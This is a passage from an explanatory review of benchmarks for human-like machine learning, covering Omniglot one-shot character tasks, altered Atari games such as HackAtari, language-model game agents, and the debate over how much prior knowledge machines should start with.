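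To measure the effect, Lake and colleagues retested prototypical networks, one of the most successful methods. A prototypical network converts each image into a point in an abstract space. It trains on many practice problems until examples of the same character lie close together, then classifies each new image as the same character as the nearest example.

| Version of the test | Background characters | Prototypical network, errors | BPL, errors |
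|---|---|---|---|
| Different alphabets, with rotated characters | 4,800 | 4.0% | not reported |
| Same alphabet, with rotated characters | 3,856 | 6.0% | not reported |
| Same alphabet, original 30 background alphabets | 964 | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| Same alphabet, 5 background alphabets | 146 | 30.1% | 4.2% |

People took the harder test in the third row, so their 4.5% error rate can't be compared directly with the network's 4.0% in the first row. On the harder test, the network made about three times as many errors as people did. With only five background alphabets, it got almost a third of its answers wrong, while BPL did nearly as well as before.

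The rotated characters added to the background set seem to have helped the network more than the easier candidates did. Trained with them, the network had an error rate of only 6.0%, even when all the candidates came from one alphabet. Without them, the rate was more than twice as high, although the smaller set also required a change in the training procedure. Lake and colleagues objected to the rotated characters because most people know only one or a few alphabets. They regard the version with five background alphabets as closer to human experience.

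The comparison with BPL is also unequal. BPL learned from recordings of pen movements, while the network learned only from images, and BPL's designers built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. The table shows that BPL needs fewer background characters, but some of that advantage comes from this extra information.

Neural networks can also do well on the harder test, in which all the candidates come from the same alphabet. A network called ARC, which compares two images by examining parts of each in turn, had an error rate of 1.5% on this test, lower than people or BPL. It had trained on rotated characters and distorted copies of the images, and it could only classify. Two years after the progress report, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) noted that most published work on Omniglot classification used the easier test, in which the candidates come from different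 alphabets.

### The visual Turing test

The other four tasks have no single correct answer, so Lake and colleagues used "visual Turing tests", named after Alan Turing's idea of testing whether a judge can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. For the task of drawing new examples of a character, judges saw the character and two grids of nine drawings, one made by nine people and the other by BPL. They had to say which grid came from the machine.

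The identification level is the percentage of judges' answers that are correct. The ideal is 50%, which is what judges would get by guessing, and at 100% they spot the machine every time. A result far below 50% is also worse than 50%, because judges who are reliably wrong can see a difference between the two sets of drawings and are only mistaken about which set is the machine's.

For new examples, BPL's identification level was 52%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. For parsing, judges watched two films of the same character being drawn, one by a person and one by BPL. They correctly told the two apart 59% of the time, so BPL's stroke order and direction were not fully human-like. The identification level was 49% for characters that had to fit an alphabet and 51% for unrestricted ones. Without the preference for reusing strokes, the level for unrestricted characters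 was 57%.

The tests could detect weaker models. When the researchers removed what BPL had learned about variation between examples, judges identified its new examples 80% of the time. With the single-stroke version, they were right 65% of the time. Training on only five background alphabets had less effect. Judges were right 52% of the time with one set of five and 57% with another.

The 49% average makes the two sets seem harder to tell apart than they were. Of the 35 judges in that test, 8 were reliably right and 10 were reliably wrong, so about half could tell the sets apart, but their answers cancelled out in the average. The result for new examples is stronger because hardly any judges were reliably right or reliably wrong. Lake and colleagues have put the tests online, with feedback after each answer.

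Even a perfect score would not mean BPL had learned everything people learn about a character. Its developers acknowledge that it has no explicit knowledge of parallel lines or symmetry. It also cannot represent an optional part, such as the bar some people put through a 7.

### Attempts to match BPL's range

When the progress report appeared in 2019, no new model had attempted all five tasks. Researchers had more often tried a single task on several data sets than several tasks on the same data set. Some neural networks that could draw new examples varied a character so much that it became a different one, while others hardly varied it at all. Since then, at least three systems have attempted four of the tasks, each leaving out a different one.

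Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept BPL's basic structure but replaced many of its fixed assumptions with neural networks. BPL's basic model treats strokes as largely independent of one another, which is unrealistic. In the new model, three networks use the drawing so far to determine where the next stroke starts, what path it takes and whether the character is complete. The model had a classification error rate of 5.7%, or about ten more mistakes than BPL in 400 trials. Feinman and Lake judged that its invented characters look more like real ones than those from BPL's basic model, although strokes sometimes join untidily. They did not run visual Turing tests to check this, and they left inventing characters for a given alphabet to future work.

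Both of these models learned from recordings of pen strokes. Gokceoglu and Akbas (2022), in *Character Generation through Self-Supervised Vectorization*, used only images. They trained a drawing program by reinforcement learning, rewarding strokes that match the image and applying a small penalty for each extra stroke. The program learned to redraw a character in few strokes, which is the parsing task. Without further training, it can also produce new examples of a character by sampling other likely ways to draw it, and invent characters for an alphabet by recombining strokes from its letters. Inventing characters not tied to an alphabet required a separately trained version, and the system does not classify characters.

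*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) describes a system that makes almost no use of background alphabets, using other characters only to choose two settings. The system divides the ink in one image into about ten overlapping patches and describes each patch by a bell-shaped distribution. It then samples extra points from these distributions to get a more general version of the character. It classifies an image by measuring how much two such versions overlap. To draw, it trains a small neural network on 500 generated versions of each character and thins the result to clean lines. It does not do parsing, which Zou and Kurtz consider less central to the challenge.

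Twenty judges identified this system's drawings 52% of the time across the three drawing tasks, which was not significantly different from chance. They slightly preferred the machine's drawings. In classification, however, the system's error rate was 29.0% when the candidates came from the same alphabet. That is about the same as the prototypical network's rate with five background alphabets, but more than six times the human rate.

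| System | Classification | New examples | Parsing | New characters for an alphabet | New characters without restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% errors | 52% identified | 59% identified | 49% identified | 51% identified |
| Feinman and Lake | 5.7% errors | no judges | no judges | not attempted | no judges |
| Gokceoglu and Akbas | not attempted | no judges | no judges | no judges | no judges, separate training |
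| Zou and Kurtz | 29.0% errors | 52% identified (average of three tasks) | not attempted | 52% identified (average of three tasks) | 52% identified (average of three tasks) |

BPL still appears to be the only model with published results on all five tasks, and judges could tell its output from people's on one of them. Two other systems were strong in one ability and weak in another, so testing only the stronger ability would have missed the weakness. ARC classified characters more accurately than people but could not draw them. Zou and Kurtz's system drew characters that passed for human work but often failed to recognise a character it had just seen.

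### Diffusion models and multimodal language models

Some of the best one-shot drawings now come from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (Boutin, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that these models had narrowed the gap with people, but that their drawings were still less original and less recognisable than human ones. *Latent Representation Matters* (Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues, 2024) reported that the gap was almost closed.

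The 2024 study used two neural networks as critics. One measured how often a classifier could assign a drawing to the right category, and the other how far the drawing departed from the example. An exact copy would be easy to recognise but not original, while a wild variation would be original but hard to recognise. The aim was to match the balance people strike between the two. Most experiments used sketches of everyday objects, with 550 categories for training and 115 new ones for testing.

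The study found that a representation designed for one-shot recognition also improved one-shot drawing, as one would expect if a single representation can serve both. The diffusion models worked on compressed descriptions of the images, and the researchers varied how they trained the part that produced these descriptions. One method, borrowed from prototypical networks, grouped drawings around a typical example of their category. The best model trained this way came within 0.04 of the human result on the study's scale. Ordinary classification training, which only taught the model to tell the existing categories apart, helped less, and its best model was 0.15 from the human result.

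The claim that the gap is almost closed applies only to drawing, which is all the models can do. Boutin and colleagues also acknowledge that the critics' scores may not match human perception. Their experiments with Omniglot showed similar trends, but only three characters in each test alphabet were new to the models, which had already trained on other characters from the same alphabets. The original challenge uses whole alphabets that the model has not seen.

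Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, are obvious candidates for a single model that can do all five tasks. There appears to be no published test of one on all five, but some studies have tested tasks similar to parts of the challenge. In *Classifying the Unknown*, Simon, Mocaer and colleagues (2025) built a multimodal model called Rosetta that classifies symbols from unfamiliar scripts by in-context learning, using a few examples in its input and no retraining. Like most work on Omniglot, the study addresses only classification.

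*The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026) tested the ability to work out what someone is writing from the movement, which is closer to parsing. In one visual condition, people were right 85% of the time for standard handwriting, 66% for cursive, and 94% when the writer went over each stroke twice. The multimodal models had low scores for every style of handwriting. This is evidence that they were poor at recovering writing from motion, although the test did not use Omniglot or ask them to draw.

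A current model that can examine an image and write code to draw one could attempt the whole Omniglot challenge, and it might do well. But Omniglot has been public since 2015, so its characters are probably in the model's training data. A convincing test would need newly invented alphabets.

Such a test would also need new tasks, because the researchers who chose the five existing ones also built BPL, and both the parsing task and the model treat a character as a sequence of strokes. In 2019 Lake and colleagues suggested several additions, including completing a partly hidden character, sorting new characters by alphabet and constructing a character from a verbal description. If evaluators kept such tasks secret until the test, developers could not train a separate component for each one in advance.

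## Do game-playing systems keep their skill when the game or the goal changes?

Networks trained on a single Atari game usually lose most of their skill when researchers change the game, even if the change makes it easier for people. A new goal is a bigger problem, because most of these networks have no way of receiving one. Language models can receive a goal in words, but the ones researchers have tested play Atari games much worse than specialised networks.

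### The alternative Frostbite goals

Lake and colleagues asked readers to imagine playing Frostbite with a different goal, and listed eleven examples. Three concern the score: getting the lowest possible total, getting as close as possible to a target such as 300 or 1,000 without going over, and beating a friend by only a little. Three concern time: surviving as long as possible, dying as quickly as possible, and finishing each level just before the character freezes. Two involve exploring, to reach the furthest level or to find hidden extras. Two involve objects, and require the player to catch as many fish as possible or to touch every ice floe on the screen exactly once. The last is to teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible.

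The list was a thought experiment, and the paper reports no test of it. It was meant to show that people can take up such goals with little or no retraining. According to the same passage, people can also cope with changes in how the game looks and explain the game to others. Later researchers changed the rules too, which gives four kinds of test.

| What changes | Example in Frostbite | What it tests | Possible measure |
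|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop just short of 1,000 points | Using the same knowledge for another purpose | Points below the target, with a fail for going over |
| Appearance | Recolour the ice floes | Recognising objects by what they do | Change in the usual score |
| Rules | Make the floes stand still | Revising one belief and keeping the rest | Score compared with that of a learner trained only on the new version |
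| Explanation | Teach a friend | Putting the knowledge into a form someone else can use | How much faster the friend learns than an untaught beginner |

Some of the goals are too easy to be good tests. A player who never leaves the shore gets the lowest possible score, and one who jumps straight into the water dies quickly. Evaluators would need to compare each result with what a player gets by doing nothing or pressing buttons at random. Stopping just short of a target score is a better test, because the player has to score well for a while and then avoid scoring. Touching each floe once is also a better test, and evaluators could score it by counting the floes touched and subtracting repeat visits.

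### Why a fixed policy cannot take a new goal

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. DQN's policy is to choose the action with the highest Q(s, a), the expected total of future rewards:

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Each R is a reward in points, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The network takes in the pixels and outputs one such total for each action, but not the events that make up the total.

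Suppose one jump leads to a fish worth 200 points, and another leads to 20 floes worth 10 points each. Leaving γ aside, the network gives both jumps a value of 200. A player who now wants only fish should take the first jump, but the two outputs are identical. Choosing the action with the lowest value would not reliably produce the lowest score either, because each value assumes that the player goes back to maximising points after that action. The values would all have to change with the goal. The network's inner layers may still contain useful information about fish and floes, but connecting it to a new goal takes more training.

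A learner with a separate model of the game can avoid this problem. The model predicts the next situation from the current one and the chosen action, regardless of the goal. A planner then tries sequences of actions in the model and picks the one with the highest total reward. Changing the goal only requires replacing the reward. If the new goal is to touch each floe once, the reward could be one point for the first visit to a floe and minus one for each repeat.

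Planning with a learned model works for a new goal only if the model predicts the things that goal depends on. A model trained the way MuZero's was, for instance, may lack details that never affected the score. A model can also be wrong about situations the player had always avoided. Planning also takes time, whereas policies learned without a model are fast but inflexible. Lake and colleagues therefore describe the two approaches as complementary, and say that people seem to combine both.

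Developers can also train a network that receives the goal as an extra input. It can switch between goals it has practised, but adding new ones usually takes substantial training. The distinction between policy and model becomes less sharp as the range of goals grows, and is much clearer for DQN, which has a single goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent must learn an increasingly accurate model of its environment to achieve more complex goals, and describes how to extract that model from the agent's policy.

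### Earlier tests: sticky actions and game modes

In the original version of the software that most researchers use to run Atari games, each game started in the same state and the same actions always had the same result, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with a program called the Brute, which repeats the best sequence it has found so far. The Brute scored 6,909 points in Asterix, while DQN scored 3,501.

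They then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the repeated experiment, the Brute scored only 308 points and DQN scored 3,123, which shows that DQN had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions.

Machado and colleagues also gave researchers access to the alternative modes that designers built into many games. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained DQN on the standard modes of four games and tested it on other modes of the same games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). In a version of Freeway where some cars speed up and slow down, it made 15.8 crossings per game, compared with 29.9 for a network trained on that version from the start. With faster and heavier traffic, it made 0.2. Extra training on the standard game eventually lowered its scores in two of the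 three other modes, a sign of overfitting.

Much of what the network had learned was still useful when it was retrained. Farebrother and colleagues took a network trained with methods that discourage memorisation and gave it another 50 million frames in the heavy traffic. It reached 25.4 crossings, while a network that started from scratch made 7.5 after twice as many frames in that mode. But 50 million frames is about 231 hours of play, so the network adapted far more slowly than people do.

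### HackAtari: making the games easier

Many of these modes are harder than the standard game, so a lower score may partly reflect the extra difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) by making games easier, since difficulty can't plausibly explain a drop in a player's score on an easier game.

The HackAtari test suite contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the player, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous position, so the opponent stands still. Other variations change colours, remove enemies or stop moving objects.

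The researchers tested six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), and PPO and IMPALA, which learn a policy more directly. Each network trained on 200 million frames of the original game, then played the original and altered versions without further learning.

For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The researchers did not use professional players because they wanted to measure how people adapt rather than how well experts play any new game.

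Blüml and colleagues calculated the change in performance after subtracting the score of random play, which they measured separately for each version:

change = [(altered − random in altered) − (original − random in original)] / |original − random in original|

A value of −100% means the player does no better than random play in the altered game. The table gives scores before and after the change for people and two of the algorithms.

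| Game and alteration | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite: floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: opponent stands still as described | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

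In Frostbite, DQN's performance fell by 96%, while people's rose by 479%. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA kept more of its skill than the other five systems, but still lost more than half of it in 10 games.

A system can still play the altered game better than people do after a large drop. IMPALA outscored the participants in five of the 15 altered games, including Pong and Space Invaders, because it had started so far ahead. The measure shows how much skill a player keeps, and a highly trained network has more skill to lose than someone with half an hour's practice.

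Blüml and colleagues also tested programs that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. These programs performed well when colours changed. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when the player was turned red, while a version of PPO that received only the outlines of objects stayed at 96. The object-based programs still did badly when the rules changed. None averaged more than 70 points in a version of Frostbite where the ice floes don't move, although one had scored 2,821 in the original. This fits Davidson and Lake's conclusion that object representations alone do not close the gap with people.

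### How far the drops reveal shortcuts

Pong provides the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so a network can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. When that paddle stops moving, DQN goes from winning easily to losing badly. Images showing which pixels influence a trained network would not have revealed this reliance on the paddle, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

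In other cases, the cause is harder to identify. When a network trained only on moving ice floes fails on still ones, it may have relied on a misleading cue, or it may output arbitrary values because the picture is unfamiliar. In Kangaroo, the problem may be the goal. The player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo but also earns points for punching monkeys. The researchers report that agents put fighting before the rescue, so removing the monkeys leaves these agents with nothing to pursue.

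Each network had trained on one fixed game, where following the opponent's paddle worked as well as following the ball, so nothing in the training favoured a better rule. HackAtari therefore shows that this kind of training does not produce robust skill, and that a high Atari score is not evidence of it. The paper's title goes further than its evidence, which leaves open whether reinforcement learning could produce robust skill with more varied training.

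The comparison with people also has weaknesses. The participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the networks could not. The participants always played the altered game last, and no group kept playing the original, so some of their improvement may come from practice. At least some of them seem to have known what would change, because the instruction screen for Freeway said "All cars are stopped." These advantages may exaggerate people's gains, but they cannot explain why a network that made 27 crossings through moving traffic made none when the cars stood still. A fairer test would also let the networks learn from 15 minutes of play in the altered game before measuring their scores. The fast learners developed for Atari 100k would be obvious candidates.

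### Programs that learn a model of the game

Programs with a separate model have done better on altered games, though researchers have tested them on only a few. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, a program that learned cause-and-effect rules from standard Breakout, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick, and used them to plan. Without further training, it could play versions with an extra wall, a shifted paddle or several balls, and it transferred better than a standard network that learned without a model.

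In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the rules. Given less than a minute of play, the model writes hundreds of short programs, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". The system gives more weight to programs that predict the game well, discards the poor ones and plans with the rest.

The researchers tested the system, without demonstrations of the new versions, on Pong with three balls and three opponents and on a rearranged level of Montezuma's Revenge with more enemies and ladders. In Pong, where −21 is the worst possible score, it scored −12.3 in the original game and −13.7 in the altered one. In Montezuma's Revenge, it collected the first key in both versions, for 100 points each time. A standard network with 100,000 steps of practice never got the key.

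The system therefore kept most of its skill, but it was not very good at Pong, where PPO reached 17 points after 20 million steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested only two games because they had to adapt the object-identification software by hand for each one. The altered versions kept the original goals, so they did not test whether the system could take up a new one.

### Language-model agents

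A user can give a language model a new goal by describing it in the prompt, without writing a new reward function, but the model may not be able to achieve it. In the *PoE-World* experiments, a language model that chose the actions itself did about as badly as random play in both versions of both games. It therefore had too little skill for the experiments to test whether skill carries over from one version to the other.

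Newer models do better, but they are still weak at these games. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 unaltered games. The models received instructions for each game, and the game paused while they chose their moves. Trained networks were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them. The models rarely misunderstood the rules, and their most common mistakes concerned movement, such as misjudging which way a ball was going. DQN, by contrast, has precise control but cannot be told what to do.

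Fu and colleagues also ran a small test that comes close to changing the goal. In the shooting game Phoenix, they added a warning to Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompt that avoiding bombs was the top priority. The model then played more cautiously, without retraining. Its average score rose from 177.9 to 195.4, but scores vary so much that the rise could be chance. The experiment shows that a prompt can change how a model plays, but not that a model could meet a precise goal, such as stopping just short of 1,000 points.

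Tests with altered rules have mostly used simple grid games. In FrozenLake, a player must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) trained a model that handles both images and text on 15 variants of the rules, then tested how well it predicted outcomes under five new ones. Its success rates on the first four were 94.2%, 99.0%, 76.1% and 59.2%. The new rules ranged from rewordings of familiar ones to unfamiliar mechanics, and the model had the most trouble with entirely new dynamics. Varied training therefore helped the model predict outcomes, but not equally for every new rule.

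Results for playing are mixed. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained an agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using a small grid with one box. The agent then did better on a larger grid with two boxes than an agent trained directly on that grid, but its skill did not transfer easily to FrozenLake. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports success on 32 new layouts and when moving between games, with no change to the model's weights. Its agent works out the rules by reasoning about what happens as it plays, so it carries over a way of learning rather than knowledge of a particular game. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that language agents in general often fail when the rules change because their developers train them in a narrow set of fixed environments.

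No one appears to have published a test of language models on the Frostbite goals or the HackAtari variations. A useful test would start with games the models already play well, and give people and models the same description of the change and the same time to adapt. Ying and colleagues suggest altering rules or goals during play, which would also let evaluators measure how long a player takes to notice that an old plan no longer works.

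## Is it fair to compare people, who bring years of experience, with systems that start from nothing?

The answer depends on what the comparison is for. If we want to know whether a person or DQN will learn a new game sooner, it is fair to compare them without adjusting for the person's experience. If we want to know whether DQN's method of learning is worse than a person's, the same comparison is unfair, because the person's experience could explain the result. Suppose a Spanish speaker and a Korean speaker start learning Italian together, and the Spanish speaker becomes fluent first. An employer who needs someone fluent in Italian would have reason to hire the Spanish speaker, but the result is poor evidence that the Spanish speaker is better at learning languages, because Spanish is much more similar to Italian than Korean is.

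### The reviewer's objection

A reviewer of the 2016 article by Lake and colleagues raised this problem, and they paraphrased the comment in their text. The reviewer thought people and DQN are better seen as "solving different tasks" than as solving the same task differently. A person comes to Frostbite after years of solving problems that have a lot in common with it, so people often know useful things before they begin, while DQN starts from scratch.

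Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this objection was another way of putting their own point. People never start from scratch, which the article calls the secret of their success. To learn like a person, a machine would also have to use rich prior knowledge to learn something new.

The reply is a good defence of the standard, but it means that the finding that DQN needed almost 500 times as much practice cannot show how much of the difference comes from the way the two learn, because they also had different histories. Richard Cooper of Birkbeck, University of London, made this criticism in a commentary published with the article by Lake and colleagues. He argued that the figure of 500 ignores the person's earlier experience, and that networks need so much practice because they bring only a learning algorithm to the task.

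If we count all earlier experience, the comparison reverses. A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours, more than 120 times as long as DQN played Frostbite. But most of those hours had nothing to do with the game, so this comparison is no fairer than the original. A fair one would count only relevant experience, and it is hard to say what that is. Some earlier experience may have been very relevant, as Lake and colleagues note that the professional tester had probably played some of the 49 games before.

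Omniglot allows a closer match between people and systems. Lake and colleagues estimate that most people have experience reading and drawing a few hundred character-like concepts at most. The prototypical network trained on only five alphabets learned from a roughly similar number, yet it made more than six times as many errors as people. The number of characters learned can't explain such a large gap, though people's many years of seeing other things might explain some of it.

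Researchers can also give a network some of the experience it lacks. Lake and colleagues describe an early attempt, Actor-Mimic, in which a network learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks for about 18.5 hours per game. It then learned new games faster than DQN did from scratch, taking one or two million frames, or roughly 5 to 9 hours of play, to reach scores that might have taken DQN four or five million. Lake and colleagues' informal impression was that people need only a few minutes to reach the same scores. Experience with other games clearly helped the network, but 13 games are a small part of the experience a person brings, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap a richer history would close.

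### How much prior knowledge helps people

Researchers can make people's knowledge useless and measure how much slower they become, instead of giving a machine more knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a game they had designed. The player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to fetch a key and take it to a door. Touching an enemy, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform sends the player back to the start.

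The researchers changed how the game looked but kept the same layout, rewards and shortest route. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't explain the goal. The table shows averages for the original and seven altered versions.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
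|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the key, door, enemies and other objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures in the empty space make it hard to see where to stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, for example by showing dangers as coins and ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
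| Coloured blocks replace the objects, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 |

When the researchers removed all the visual clues, people took about 11 times as long and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the averages cover only people who finished, they understate how hard this version was.

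The players' routes help explain the delay. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. Players of the original game had inferred the goal from knowing what keys are for, while players who saw only blocks had to find it by exploring.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations matter more than specific facts. The most important in their ranking is the expectation that anything that stands out is worth investigating, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Knowledge of what spikes or ladders do ranks lower. They point out that infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in about the same order. Two-month-olds seem to expect objects to move as connected wholes, but children don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months.

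This ranking is less certain than the main result, because some versions removed two kinds of clue at once. The version that hid what the objects were took 2.5 minutes longer than the original, and the version that also added decoys took another 3.4 minutes. Texturing the empty space added 2.9 minutes, and making every platform look different as well added another 2.9. These differences are too similar to support a firm order.

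The results may also explain why blurring the animals in Frostbite made so little difference in the 2017 experiment by Tsividis and colleagues. The blurred animals still stood out as separate objects, so players lost some specific facts but kept most of the general clues.

#### The machine control

To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program that had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. They gave the program extra rewards for curiosity because standard methods were too slow to solve the small game. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers hid the objects' meaning, added decoys or disguised the places where a player could stand. This supports their explanation that people did worse because they could no longer use what they knew, although the averages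 cover only five successful training runs per version, too few to rule out a modest effect.

The program took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers suspect this is because it used a convolutional network, whose filters treat similar patterns alike. If they are right, even a network that starts "from scratch" has some useful knowledge built in.

A comparison on another simple game suggests how much of the gap visual knowledge explains. Forty people finished the normal version with about 3,000 key presses on average, and another 40 needed about 6,500 when the graphics gave no clues. The program needed about 4 million actions in either case, so removing the clues reduced people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600.

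This does not mean that people's learning method is 600 times better, because they still knew that the left arrow normally moves a character left, that things fall, and that games have goals. In the larger game, reversing the controls raised the average time to about 3 minutes, as did turning the picture on its side so that things fell sideways. The researchers also built a version with no visual clues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. So prior knowledge accounts for a large part of people's speed, but no experiment of this kind can remove all of that knowledge and measure how fast people learn without it.

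Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that reaching the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. This ended the game before they could find rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that starts with knowledge of games

In 2021, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tested what happens when a machine starts with some of this knowledge. They called their approach theory-based reinforcement learning and their program EMPA, short for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent.

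EMPA receives objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, so it does not have to discover that games contain objects. It also starts with a language for describing the types of object in a game, how each type moves, what happens when two types touch, and what counts as winning or losing. It still has to learn which rules hold in a particular game. It uses Bayes' rule to favour the rules that best predict what happens, chooses actions that will reveal more about the rules, such as touching an unfamiliar object, and simulates possible moves to find a way to win.

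Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with people on 90 Atari-style games. EMPA learned new games within minutes, at close to human speed, and could handle new levels. Its exploration also resembled people's in some detail.

The result shows that a machine with suitable knowledge can learn about as fast as people. But EMPA's knowledge suited these games unusually well, because the researchers had written the games in much the same language that EMPA uses for its theories. People who try an unfamiliar Atari game have no guarantee that their knowledge will fit it, and they have to work out from the picture what the objects are. The researchers also supplied EMPA's knowledge themselves, so the result doesn't show where a general-purpose learner would get it.

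### Should developers build knowledge in?

Most of the researchers who commented on the 2016 article accepted that fast learning needs prior knowledge, but they disagreed about who or what should provide it.

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, argued that machines should learn their own models with as little hand-engineering as possible. The commentary came from DeepMind, which had created DQN. It noted that physics and human psychology are convenient examples because mature sciences already describe them. A programmer would find it much harder to write down what a machine needs to know about conversation, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water and polar bears.

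Botvinick and colleagues also questioned how Lake and colleagues count data. In their 2016 article, Lake and colleagues had criticised a neural network for needing extensive pretraining before it could draw new Omniglot characters from one example. But BPL's stroke-based design came from its designers' long experience, which Botvinick and colleagues call the designers' "pretraining". The neural network could also learn to produce faces without changes to its design, whereas BPL's strokes are useful only for characters.

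The objection is right that a comparison should count built-in knowledge. This applies to neural networks too, because their designers also make choices based on experience. Botvinick and colleagues accept this and favour building in very general assumptions. Convolutional networks, for example, are built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Another network, built on the assumption that physical systems consist of interacting objects, learned to predict such systems and could handle numbers of objects it had not seen in training.

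In *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues agreed that people often learn quickly because of what they already know, but thought that general-purpose learning could provide that knowledge. They asked where a person would get the knowledge that BPL starts with. Evolution might explain some of people's expectations about objects, but it is an implausible source of knowledge about writing systems, which people invented recently.

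Their alternative was to train networks on many related tasks, which is how people learn over their lives. Someone learning chess gets much more feedback than just the result of each game. They also try to predict their opponent's moves, and a teacher may explain why a position is bad. Each task limits how the learner can represent the game, as in the argument for testing several abilities together, but here the tasks also shape what is learned.

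Hansen and colleagues also describe how slow training can produce fast learning. Suppose developers give a network thousands of small problems, each of which requires it to classify something new from a single example. The network improves gradually, but by the end it can solve a new problem immediately. An evaluator who looks only at the last problem would conclude that the network learns from one example, while one who counts the whole training would conclude that it needed thousands of problems. Both would be right, and the same could be true of an adult who learns a new letter at a glance.

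Davis and Marcus (2017), in *Causal generative models are just a start*, were more concerned with the form this knowledge takes. They agreed that complex reasoning needs rich models, but thought that Lake and colleagues defined models too narrowly. BPL recognises a character by reconstructing how someone drew it. But people can recognise a cat in a painting, a marble sculpture or a cloud, though very different processes produced them and most people know little about how clouds form. Children also learn to recognise letters well before they can write them properly.

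Davis and Marcus made a similar point about physics. If you carry some small creatures in a closed steel box, you know that they will stay inside, even if you don't know what they are or how they move. A detailed simulation could not start without that information. Simulations can also be too accurate to model people. The software researchers used to model how people judge falling blocks would also handle a gyroscope correctly, while most people find gyroscopes baffling. Developers who build in the wrong kind of knowledge might therefore produce a machine that does well on a few tasks but does not generalise as people do.

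In *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017), their response to commentators, Lake, Ullman and colleagues wrote that many found the proposed ingredients helpful but disagreed about their origin and structure. They related the disagreement to three old debates: nature versus nurture, whether knowledge forms coherent theories or only fragments, and whether the mind works with symbols. They preferred to look for ways past these debates rather than take sides.

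Lake and colleagues had already allowed for this answer in the original article. They took no firm position on whether the ingredients come from genes or from early experience, and they acknowledged that people might learn some of the structure built into BPL and that a human-like machine should eventually do so too. But they doubted that more data and computing power would be enough, because evolution changed the structure of the brain over millions of years, whereas training adjusts connection strengths within a structure that researchers have chosen. Researchers were still doing most of the work of finding better structures.

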